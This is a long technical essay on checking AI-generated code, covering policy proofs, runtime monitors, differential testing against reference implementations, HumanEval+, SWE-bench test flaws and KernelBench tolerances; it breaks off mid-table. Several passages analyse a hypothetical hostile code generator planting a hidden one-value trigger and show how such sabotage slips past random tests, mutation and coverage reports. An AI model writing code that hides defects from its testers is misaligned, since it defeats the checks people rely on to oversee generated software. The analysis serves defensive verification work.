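VeriGuard proves that the policy function satisfies the constraints, but not that either matches what the user wanted. Suppose the function checks every address in an email's "To" field, and the constraint requires it to approve the email only if all those addresses belong to the company. The proof succeeds, but an email with an outside address in the "Cc" field still passes, because the model overlooked that field when writing both the function and the constraint. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is useful only if the user checks the constraints by hand.

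The proof also doesn't cover the model that extracts the details in step 5. VeriGuard's instructions include an example where a text gives one recipient's email address but only another's name. The expected output lists a company address for both, so the model has to guess the second one. The policy function would approve the guessed address whether or not the email goes there. The driver mediator avoids this problem because it takes the details from the kernel's request and carries out exactly the command it checked.

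VeriGuard still made errors on Mind2Web-SC, a test of rules for web-browsing agents. With two of the three models tested, it missed 1% of the forbidden actions, although the paper's text describes it as blocking every violation. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it refused were permitted under the rules.

The same distinction applies to policies that people write. Amer and colleagues point out that enforcing a policy exactly doesn't show that the policy covers what safety requires. They add that blocking too much can also do harm, for example by withholding a warning that someone needed.

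### The four variants

A monitor between the program and the operating system can stop the file-writing variant however the code is written, because it only has to recognize the request to write a file. Writing through `open`, through pandas, or through the indirect methods that get past filters on Python code always ends in that request to the operating system. A scanner, by contrast, needs separate rules for `open` and for pandas.

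If the monitor then ends the program, the user gets no total. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor could skip the write and let the function return its total, which is correct in this variant.

The other three variants perform no forbidden actions. They calculate a number and return it, just as the correct version does, so a policy about files and networks allows them. To catch them, the policy has to treat the returned total as an effect that needs approval.

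A simple policy would use the fact that no entry may move the total by more than the cap. For *n* amounts, a correct total always lies between −*n* × cap and *n* × cap. A stricter policy would have the mediator calculate the total itself and require the two to match:

| Variant | No file writes | Total within *n* × cap | Total matches the mediator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-writing | Stops it | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
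| Single-value | Lets it pass | Stops it at the bad cap, but only if every amount is at least the cap | Stops it at the bad cap |
| Long-list | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Stops it if the missing amounts change the total |
| Misread | Lets it pass | Stops it if large refunds push the total below the limit | Stops it if any refund exceeds the cap |

Under the strict policy, the mediator compares the totals on every run, so it catches the extra cent the first time the single bad cap comes up, even if nobody found that cap in advance.

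But if a mediator can calculate the total, the generated function is unnecessary. The driver mediator is useful because checking a command is much easier than producing one, but checking a sum this short is not much easier than calculating it. And if the mediator's author also overlooked refunds, the mediator would approve the misread variant's total and reject the correct one.

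## HumanEval+: testing against a reference implementation

A second program is useful for testing the generated function in advance, though calculating every total with both would make the generated function pointless. *Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If one of them is a *reference implementation*, a program the tester already trusts, its outputs serve as the oracle.

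People may want a new version of a program they trust because the old one is slow or hard to extend. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's developers rewrote a function that turns whole numbers into short strings of digits and letters. Django uses these strings to encode the time in password-reset tokens, so the new function has to return exactly the same strings as the old one. Benchmarks for language models also need trusted programs as references, because they grade programs that nobody has read.

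### Running both programs

A differential test repeats five steps:

1. Generate an input.
2. Discard it if the program is not required to handle it.
3. Run both programs on it.
4. Compare the outputs. Whole numbers and text usually have to match exactly, while decimals may differ slightly because of rounding.
5. If the outputs differ, keep the input.

Someone then has to work out which program is wrong. The table compares the correct version of `total` with the misread variant, using a cap of 500:

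| Amounts | Reference | Misread variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 700 | 550 | 550 | Agree |
| 50, −300 | −250 | −250 | Agree |
| 50, 700, −900 | 50 | −350 | Differ, so the tester keeps this input |

A tester who generated no refunds larger than the cap would never see a difference.

### Inputs that do not count

The second step relies on a *precondition*, a statement of which inputs a program must handle. Without one, the test can flag a correct program as wrong. The reference limits each amount with `max(-cap, min(a, cap))`. Another programmer might write `min(cap, max(-cap, a))`, which gives the same result for every permitted cap. But for a cap of −5 and an amount of 3, the first expression gives 5 and the second gives −5. Neither is wrong, because the request rules out negative caps.

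A precondition that excludes too much causes misses instead. If the tester wrongly assumed that amounts are never negative, the second step would discard every input that could expose the misread variant.

When a new version replaces an old one, the new version's author might also narrow its precondition until the two versions agree. Lwin prevents this by requiring the new version to accept every input the old one accepted and produce the same result on each.

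### How EvalPlus extended HumanEval

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard benchmark for generated code. It has 164 Python problems, each with a short description, a reference solution and a few tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that the tests were too weak. One problem asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then put them into a Python set, which does not guarantee any order. The solution passed because the elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's tests.

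The team built a tool called EvalPlus to generate more tests:

1. *Seeds.* ChatGPT received the reference solution, some existing test inputs and a request for interesting new ones. It wrote about 30 inputs per problem.
2. *Mutation.* EvalPlus repeatedly picked an input at random and changed it slightly, according to its type. It added or subtracted 1 from a number, for example, or removed, repeated, inserted or replaced an item in a list. Valid results joined the pool, so EvalPlus could change them again. It aimed for 1,000 new inputs per problem, within an hour.
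3. *Filtering.* The team wrote preconditions for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that violated them.
4. *Comparison.* The generated program had to match the reference on every input, and it failed if it took more than four times as long as the reference (or 200 milliseconds, if that was longer).

The seeds and the mutations complement each other. A model can write seeds with a particular structure, such as palindromes, but asking it for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive. Mutation is fast but rarely creates such structure when the seed lacks it.

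The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764.1 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. One of the new inputs exposed the unordered set. Almost every model scored lower on the new tests. The table shows the share of problems that four of the 26 models solved with a single attempt:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
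| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3% | 67.1% |

The ranking changed too. Neither of the CodeLlama models beat ChatGPT on the original tests, but both did on the new ones.

### Which tests found the errors

The choice of tests turned out to matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues also built small test sets, each of which added a few of the new tests to the original ones. They tried several ways of choosing which to add:

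| Tests added to the original ones | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to take every branch that the full set takes | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same artificial bugs as the full set | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| The full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

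The full set caught 20 more incorrect GPT-4 solutions than the original tests did. Tests chosen to take every branch (every way an `if` or a loop can go) caught only four of those 20. Tests chosen because other models had failed them caught 16, with fewer than 14 tests per problem. This suggests that models often fail on the same inputs, which makes past failures a good source of tests for accidental errors. They are less useful against sabotage, because a saboteur has no reason to repeat other models' mistakes.

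### Errors in the reference solutions

A comparison with a reference solution is only as reliable as that solution. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 reference solutions, compared their versions with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow.

One of the faulty solutions was supposed to check whether a date is valid. It contained this condition for rejecting a date:

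```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Because the author left out a pair of brackets and Python evaluates `and` before `or`, the condition rejects the 31st of any month, including 31 December. None of HumanEval's own tests included such a date. With this reference as the oracle, a correct program would fail any test that included one, and a program with the same missing brackets would pass.

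### HumanEval+ in 2026

The problems and solutions have been public for years, so they are probably in newer models' training data. The strongest models now score near the maximum. *Beyond Passing Tests* treats HumanEval+ only as a "legacy anchor", a way to compare new results with old ones. It also re-ran ten techniques for improving generated code. On the two models that were most often correct without help, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. A difference in HumanEval+ scores may therefore reveal little about how models handle new problems.

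Researchers still use these benchmarks because they are familiar and take few resources to run. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures correctness with HumanEval+, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses the original HumanEval, though it notes that the benchmark is easy by 2025 standards. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-rebench keep adding tasks so that some are always too recent for a model to have trained on.

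Training a model on the problems distorts its scores, but the tests are still valid for judging a particular program. A program that disagrees with a correct reference on a permitted input is wrong, whether or not its author had seen the problem before.

### What a clean run implies

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random, independently of each other. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

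(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests. The probability that this program's failure rate is below 3/*n* also depends on how common bad programs are, so it may not be 95%.

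Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use the exact form of the rule in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. A tester needs ln δ / ln(1 − ε) tests, rounded up, to rule out failure rates above ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this is 2,995 tests, compared with 3,000 from the approximation.

The "failure rate" in this rule refers to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The rule does not imply that a program that passes 764 tests in HumanEval+ fails on less than 0.4% of inputs, because EvalPlus did not draw its inputs from everyday use, and inputs mutated from the same seed are not independent.

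### One bad cap in four billion

The single-value variant of `total` adds its extra cent for only one of the 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible caps, whatever the amounts are. A tester can therefore use one short list throughout and vary only the cap. The table shows how the search would go at a million tests per second:

| Method | Tests | Time | Chance of finding the bad cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random caps | 1 million | 1 second | 0.023% |
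| Random caps | 4.29 billion | 72 minutes | 63% |
| Random caps | 12.9 billion | 3.6 hours | 95% |
| Every cap once | 4.29 billion | 72 minutes | 100% |

Trying every cap gives certainty with a third as many tests as random testing needs to reach 95%, because random draws repeat caps that have already passed.

Trying everything works here only because whether the program fails depends on one 32-bit number. If the extra cent appeared only for one combination of a cap and a 32-bit first amount, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations to try, which would take about 585,000 years at the same speed.

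EvalPlus would do worse than random testing on this variant. Its mutations change a number by 1 at a time, so even 1,000 mutations could only raise a cap from 500 to 1,500. Such small changes work well for accidental bugs, which often occur near special values such as zero or a limit, but the bad cap is more than a billion away.

A tester can also measure *coverage*, or how much of the generated program the tests run. If the variant contains `if cap == 1618033988: result += 1`, a coverage report will show that the addition never ran, and a reader might ask what it is for. But the author could write `result += (cap == 1618033988)` instead. This line does the same thing, because Python treats a true comparison as 1 when adding, but it runs in every test.

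### Defects outside the tested inputs

The 3/*n* rule still holds when the code generator is hostile, but it only limits how often the program fails on inputs drawn the way the tester draws them, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose real caps are below $1,000, so the tester draws a million caps from 0 to 100,000 cents. If every test passes, the failure rate for such caps is below three in a million with 95% confidence. For the single-value variant this rate is zero, but an attacker who can choose the cap can still get a wrong total every time by using the one value, outside the tested range, that triggers the failure.

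Keeping the tests secret stops a generator from returning right answers on a known list of inputs and wrong ones elsewhere, but it doesn't help against the single-value variant, whose author doesn't need to know which caps the tester will draw.

Tests can also miss accidental defects. The *long-list* variant ignores amounts only from the 65th onwards. If the tester generates lists of up to 20 items, a billion tests will all pass. If the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 36% of the lists are long enough, and ten tests will find the defect about 99% of the time, provided the ignored amounts would have changed the total. Mutation lengthens lists slowly because each change adds at most one item. When a pool of 30 seeds has grown by 1,000 inputs, an input is on average only three or four changes away from a seed. EvalPlus would probably miss this variant unless ChatGPT happened to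 include a long list among the seeds.

Comparing return values would not catch the *file-writing* variant even if a tester could try every input, because the variant's totals are always right. The comparison has to include whatever the tester cares about, such as which files changed during each run. Lwin compares return values and error types, but not error messages, memory use or running time, so a new version could become much slower and still count as compatible.

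### Comparing generated programs with each other

A tester without a reference implementation can ask a model for several programs and compare their outputs. If each input has only one correct output, two programs can disagree only when at least one is wrong. Valentin and colleagues use this to bound the error rate. Let *E* be the probability that a generated program is wrong on a random input, and *I* the probability that two generated programs disagree on it. The chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 2*E*, so *I* ≤ 2*E*. If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 5%.

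The team took ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Comparing the programs' outputs revealed disagreements in 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a reference showed an error, and in 69% of such tasks on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The comparison missed the rest mostly because programs by the same model can share a mistake. Adding programs helped more than adding inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 programs to 50 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81%, while going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised it from 68% to 74%.

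Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but their proof assumes that every input has exactly one right output. The request for `total` can be read in two ways, so two programs might handle refunds differently even though each follows a reasonable reading. This difference would be useful because it would show the person who made the request that it was unclear.

### Checking the output of every run

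A user can check each output as the program produces it, instead of testing the program in advance. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) developed this idea as the *program checker*, a separate program that accepts or rejects a result. Like the driver mediator, it is useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, one can check a division by multiplying the answer by the divisor.

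Sorting is the standard example. A sorted list has to meet two conditions: the numbers must be in order, and they must be the same numbers as before, each appearing as often as before. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3, 2:

| Output | In order | Same numbers, equally often | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 1, 3, 2, 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | Yes | No | Reject |

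A careless checker might accept the last output, since it has the right length and every number in it occurs in the input.

Checking the order takes one pass through the list. For the second condition, Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* has the sorting program supply a *certificate*, extra output that makes its answer easy to check. Here the certificate lists each number's position in the input. For 1, 2, 3, 3, it is 2, 4, 1, 3. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the number matches, and marks the position as used. It rejects the output if a position appears twice. The output 1, 2, 2, 3 would fail because the input contains only one 2, so the certificate would have to list position 4 twice for both 2s to match.

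No certificate can make a wrong output pass the checker, so the guarantee holds even if a hostile generator wrote the sorting program.

Another method needs no certificate but leaves a small chance of error. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* explains how to turn the input numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ into the polynomial (*x* − *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)…(*x* − *a*ₙ), do the same for the output, and compare the two at random values of *x*. For two lists of *n* numbers, the polynomials are identical if the lists contain the same numbers equally often, and otherwise agree at no more than *n* − 1 values of *x*. With 1,000 numbers and one *x* chosen at random from a trillion possibilities, a wrong output passes with a probability below one in a billion. Unlike the 3/*n* rule, this bound holds for every input, even one chosen by an attacker who doesn't know *x* in advance, because the randomness comes from the checker rather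 than the choice of inputs.

When the checker accepts a run, the certificate method guarantees that the run's output is the correctly sorted input, provided that the two conditions fully describe what the user wants, the checker works, and nothing changes the list after the check. Namjoshi and Zuck proved their checker correct. The checker depends only on the definition of sorting, so it works for any sorting program that supplies the certificate, and a model can rewrite the program without anyone writing a new proof.

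A sorting program with the long-list or single-value defect might pass every test before it is used, but the checker would reject its first wrong output. The user would then need another way to get an answer, such as a slower sorting program they trust. The checker doesn't detect files that the program writes, and it has no output to check if the program runs forever.

Certificates can also take less work than a full proof. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a compiler step of about 1,000 lines whose proof took roughly 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. Adding certificates to the same kind of step took 200 lines and three weeks.

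Some answers are hard to certify, however. If a program outputs a route that should visit every town on a map exactly once, a checker can follow the route to confirm that it does. But if its output is that no such route exists, the obvious certificate is a list of all possible routes, which may be far too long to check even for a few dozen towns.

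## SWE-bench: when the tests themselves are wrong

Most programming work changes a large existing program, which rarely has a trusted second version to compare it with but usually has tests that its developers wrote. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, evaluates language models on 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, and uses the developers' tests as its oracle. Researchers have found that these tests reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones.

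### How SWE-bench grades a patch

On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, users report bugs and request features by opening an *issue*. To resolve it, a developer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), each SWE-bench task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file.

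The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. It doesn't see the tests. It writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs two groups of tests on the result:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch breaks anything else.

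A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to judge other solutions to the same problem.

The first version of the benchmark contained many tasks with vague descriptions or overly specific tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers help filter out these tasks. The remaining 500 tasks form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

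### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks:

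| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of the code that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests for a fix to Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. A fix that gives the function another name fails. |
| The tests check features that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | A pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, resolved three issues. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. |
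| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks in the audit. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and a test that rejects correct patches is one reason a model would fail. Such tests are therefore probably more common among the 138 than among the 362 unaudited tasks. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of all 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because weak tests make a task easy to pass.

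Flawed tests can favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. For some tasks, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the description. On a task like the Django one, a pass may show only that the model remembered the human fix.

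OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew this recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents investigated them. A researcher reviewed the agents' findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

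A model can still pass some "broken" tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if OpenAI's estimate that 30% are broken is right, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered some unstated requirements. Other tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

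### Wrong patches that pass

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a weak test from Seaborn, a charting library. To resolve the issue, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from each input separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. The benchmark's test had data missing from both inputs, so the lengths still matched and the patch passed. If a value is missing only from x, the patched function stops with an error.

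To find tasks with insufficient tests, the researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the human fix and the generated patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 were wrong.

The benchmark also parsed some test results incorrectly. It identifies which tests passed by searching their printed output with regular expressions. Some Django tests print their results over two lines, and the benchmark recorded a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such errors changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches.

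With both corrections, Yu and colleagues identified 169 wrong patches that had counted as correct. The effect on any one agent's score was modest. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent. The method can't assess tasks that no agent had passed, since it needs a passing patch to compare with the human fix.

Another weakness is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed.

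The team then looked for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, has a language model write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the generated patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't prove that the generated patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand:

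| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also rejected ordinary points. The patch turned the check off under that setting, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too. |
| Correct | 4 | The human fix included a change that had nothing to do with the issue. |
| Undecidable | 51 | Saving a chart in Matplotlib, a plotting library, caused an error. Both fixes removed the error, but only the human one kept the chart's drawing surface available after reloading. The issue doesn't mention this. |

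Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, counting only those that are certainly wrong. If all the undecidable ones were wrong too, the estimate would be about 31%. An earlier manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), found that about 22% of one agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong or incomplete.

The undecidable cases show why adding tests does not fully solve the problem. A test that requires the drawing surface to remain available rejects patches that do everything the issue asks, but without that test the benchmark accepts patches the developers may not want. Stricter tests reduce misses but can add false alarms, unless someone also makes the issue description more precise.

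### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers know many requirements that nobody wrote down, so their judgement could also serve as an oracle. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

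This figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so the result does not mean that half of the passing patches contain bugs. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a pull request after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

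Some requirements that maintainers raise in review can be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks such requirements, for example compatibility, separately from the requested functionality. Many patches that passed the functional tests violated these requirements.

METR found few correct patches that the tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI's audit looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A patch that fails because of a badly designed test may also be wrong for another reason. OpenAI also deliberately picked tasks that were hard to pass, and METR's sample of failed patches was small.

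### Independent programs with the same mistakes

In all these cases, someone found the faulty tests by comparing them with a better test, a clearer description or an expert's opinion. A mistake is harder to find when the program and its oracle share it, because the two then agree.

Engineers have long hoped that separate authors would make separate mistakes. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Suppose three versions each fail on a share *p* of inputs. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is

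3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, the vote is at risk on about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, that rises to one in 1,000, the same as for a single version.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, but on 1,255 inputs two or more failed together, far more than independence would predict. On a few inputs, as many as eight versions failed.

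The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the paper's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level but only for "the particular problem that was programmed". Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs can greatly overstate the group's reliability, but not that additional versions are useless.

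Each additional version of a program used to take about as much work to write as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that language models have greatly reduced that work and that people are trying N-version programming again. Programs from one model are probably even less independent than programs by different people, because the same training shaped all of them. Using several models may not solve this problem, since the HumanEval+ results suggest that different models often fail on the same inputs.

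### When a model's programs all agree

Valentin and colleagues define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the rate at which its programs disagree with each other. The model's error rate is at least half its incoherence, but incoherence gives no upper bound, so a model whose programs always agree could have any error rate.

The request for `total` shows why. Suppose a model writes either the correct version or the misread variant, and the test input includes a refund larger than the cap, for which the two give different totals. If a share *w* of the programs are misread, two randomly chosen programs disagree with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*):

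| Share of misread programs | Incoherence | Lower bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An incoherence of 18% is compatible with an error rate of 10%, where a majority vote would pick the right total, or 90%, where it would pick the wrong one. If the model misreads the request the same way every time, its programs all return the same wrong total and the incoherence is 0%.

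Complete agreement on wrong answers also occurs in practice. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% overall and 19% on tasks where a model's ten programs showed no disagreement. On HumanEval, the figures were 11% and 5%. Agreement was therefore a sign of better code, but not a reliable one. Some of the apparent errors may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference solutions, a possible problem that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

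More varied programs reveal more errors, but only if at least one program avoids the mistake. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely words. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of faulty tasks that incoherence detected from 54% to 81%.

Incoherence is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether to accept a particular program. Ranking 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). But a highly ranked model can still write a wrong program for a given task.

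### A reference with the same misreading

Suppose a tester also overlooks refunds and writes this reference for the example function:

```python
def reference(amounts, cap):
    return sum(min(a, cap) for a in amounts)
```

The misread variant uses a loop instead, but it calculates the same total. With a cap of 500 and the amounts 50, 700 and −900, the test gives the wrong verdict on both the misread variant and the correct version:

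| Program | Its total | Reference total | Verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread variant | −350 | −350 | Pass | Miss |
| Correct version | 50 | −350 | Fail | False alarm |

The misread variant agrees with the reference on every input, so it would pass even if we tested every possible cap and list. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help, because it only puts an upper bound on how often the two disagree.

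The same thing could happen in SWE-bench if a developer misunderstood an issue and built the misunderstanding into both the fix and its tests. The tests would then accept a patch based on the same misunderstanding and reject a correct one.

A tester using the faulty reference would also reject the file-writing, single-value and long-list variants once a short list contained a large refund. All three normally give the right total for such a list, so the rejection would have nothing to do with their actual defects.

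A test can catch the misread variant only if its expected output comes from someone who knows what the cap is for. If the person who asked for the function says that a refund of 900 should count as −500, a single test with that refund exposes the mistake. But that person left refunds out of the original request and may not think of them now.

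## GPU kernels compared with a PyTorch reference

Even when a trusted reference gives the right output, a tester may be unsure whether another program is correct, because programs that calculate with decimals rarely agree to the last digit. The tester has to decide how large a difference to allow. This choice matters for programs that run on graphics processors, which people now ask language models to make as fast as possible.

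A *graphics processing unit* (GPU) is a chip with many simple cores that work in parallel. A *GPU kernel* is a function that thousands of threads run on the chip at once, each on its own part of the data. AI models consist largely of operations on *tensors*, which are grids of numbers. PyTorch, a popular library for building these models, supplies kernels for the common operations.

Companies spend so much on running these kernels that a faster one can save a lot of money. But fast kernels are hard to write. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was five years old before an efficient kernel for its central step appeared.

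### How KernelBench grades a kernel

KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each gives a model a working PyTorch program and asks for a faster replacement. Of these, 100 tasks cover single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 cover short sequences of operations, and 50 cover complete AI models. The PyTorch program then serves as the reference:

1. *Inputs.* The task's code generates five random inputs. Their values vary but their shapes do not, because the best kernel depends on the size of the tensors.
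2. *Correctness.* Both programs run on each input. Every number *k* in the kernel's output must be close to the matching number *r* in the reference output. For a tolerance τ, this means |*k* − *r*| ≤ τ + τ|*r*|.
3. *Speed.* The benchmark times 100 runs of each program and compares the averages.

The score, fast*ₚ*, is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. Suppose a model writes kernels for four tasks. Three are correct, with speed-ups of 0.8, 1.5 and 3, and the fourth is wrong, with a speed-up of 50. The model's fast₁ is 50% if the wrong kernel fails the test.

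Ouyang and colleagues chose to test kernels on five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty were correct on all 100 random inputs, 19 returned wrong values on every input, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned tensors of the wrong shape. No kernel was correct on some inputs and wrong on others, so testing on five inputs gave the same results as testing on 100.

### Why correct kernels disagree

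A 32-bit *floating-point* number holds about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds every result to fit. The order of additions therefore matters:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, because each addition of 1 rounds back down.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

A GPU adds a long list quickly by giving each thread a part of it, so a fast kernel usually adds in a different order from PyTorch and can round differently. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) name other sources of small differences, such as the approximations kernels use for exponentials. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that rounding alone can produce differences of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ on these tasks. A test for exact equality would therefore reject most valid optimizations.

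### An error smaller than the tolerance

One KernelBench task calculates the *hinge loss*, which measures how badly predictions fit a list of targets, each +1 or −1. For a prediction *p* and a target *t*, the loss is 1 − *p* × *t*, or 0 if that is negative. The program averages this over a grid of predictions in which each column has its own target. Zhang and colleagues found that a model called Kimi K2.6 had written a kernel that matched the targets with the rows instead. On a small grid with the targets +1 and −1, the mistake is obvious:

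| | Predictions | Correct losses | The kernel's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
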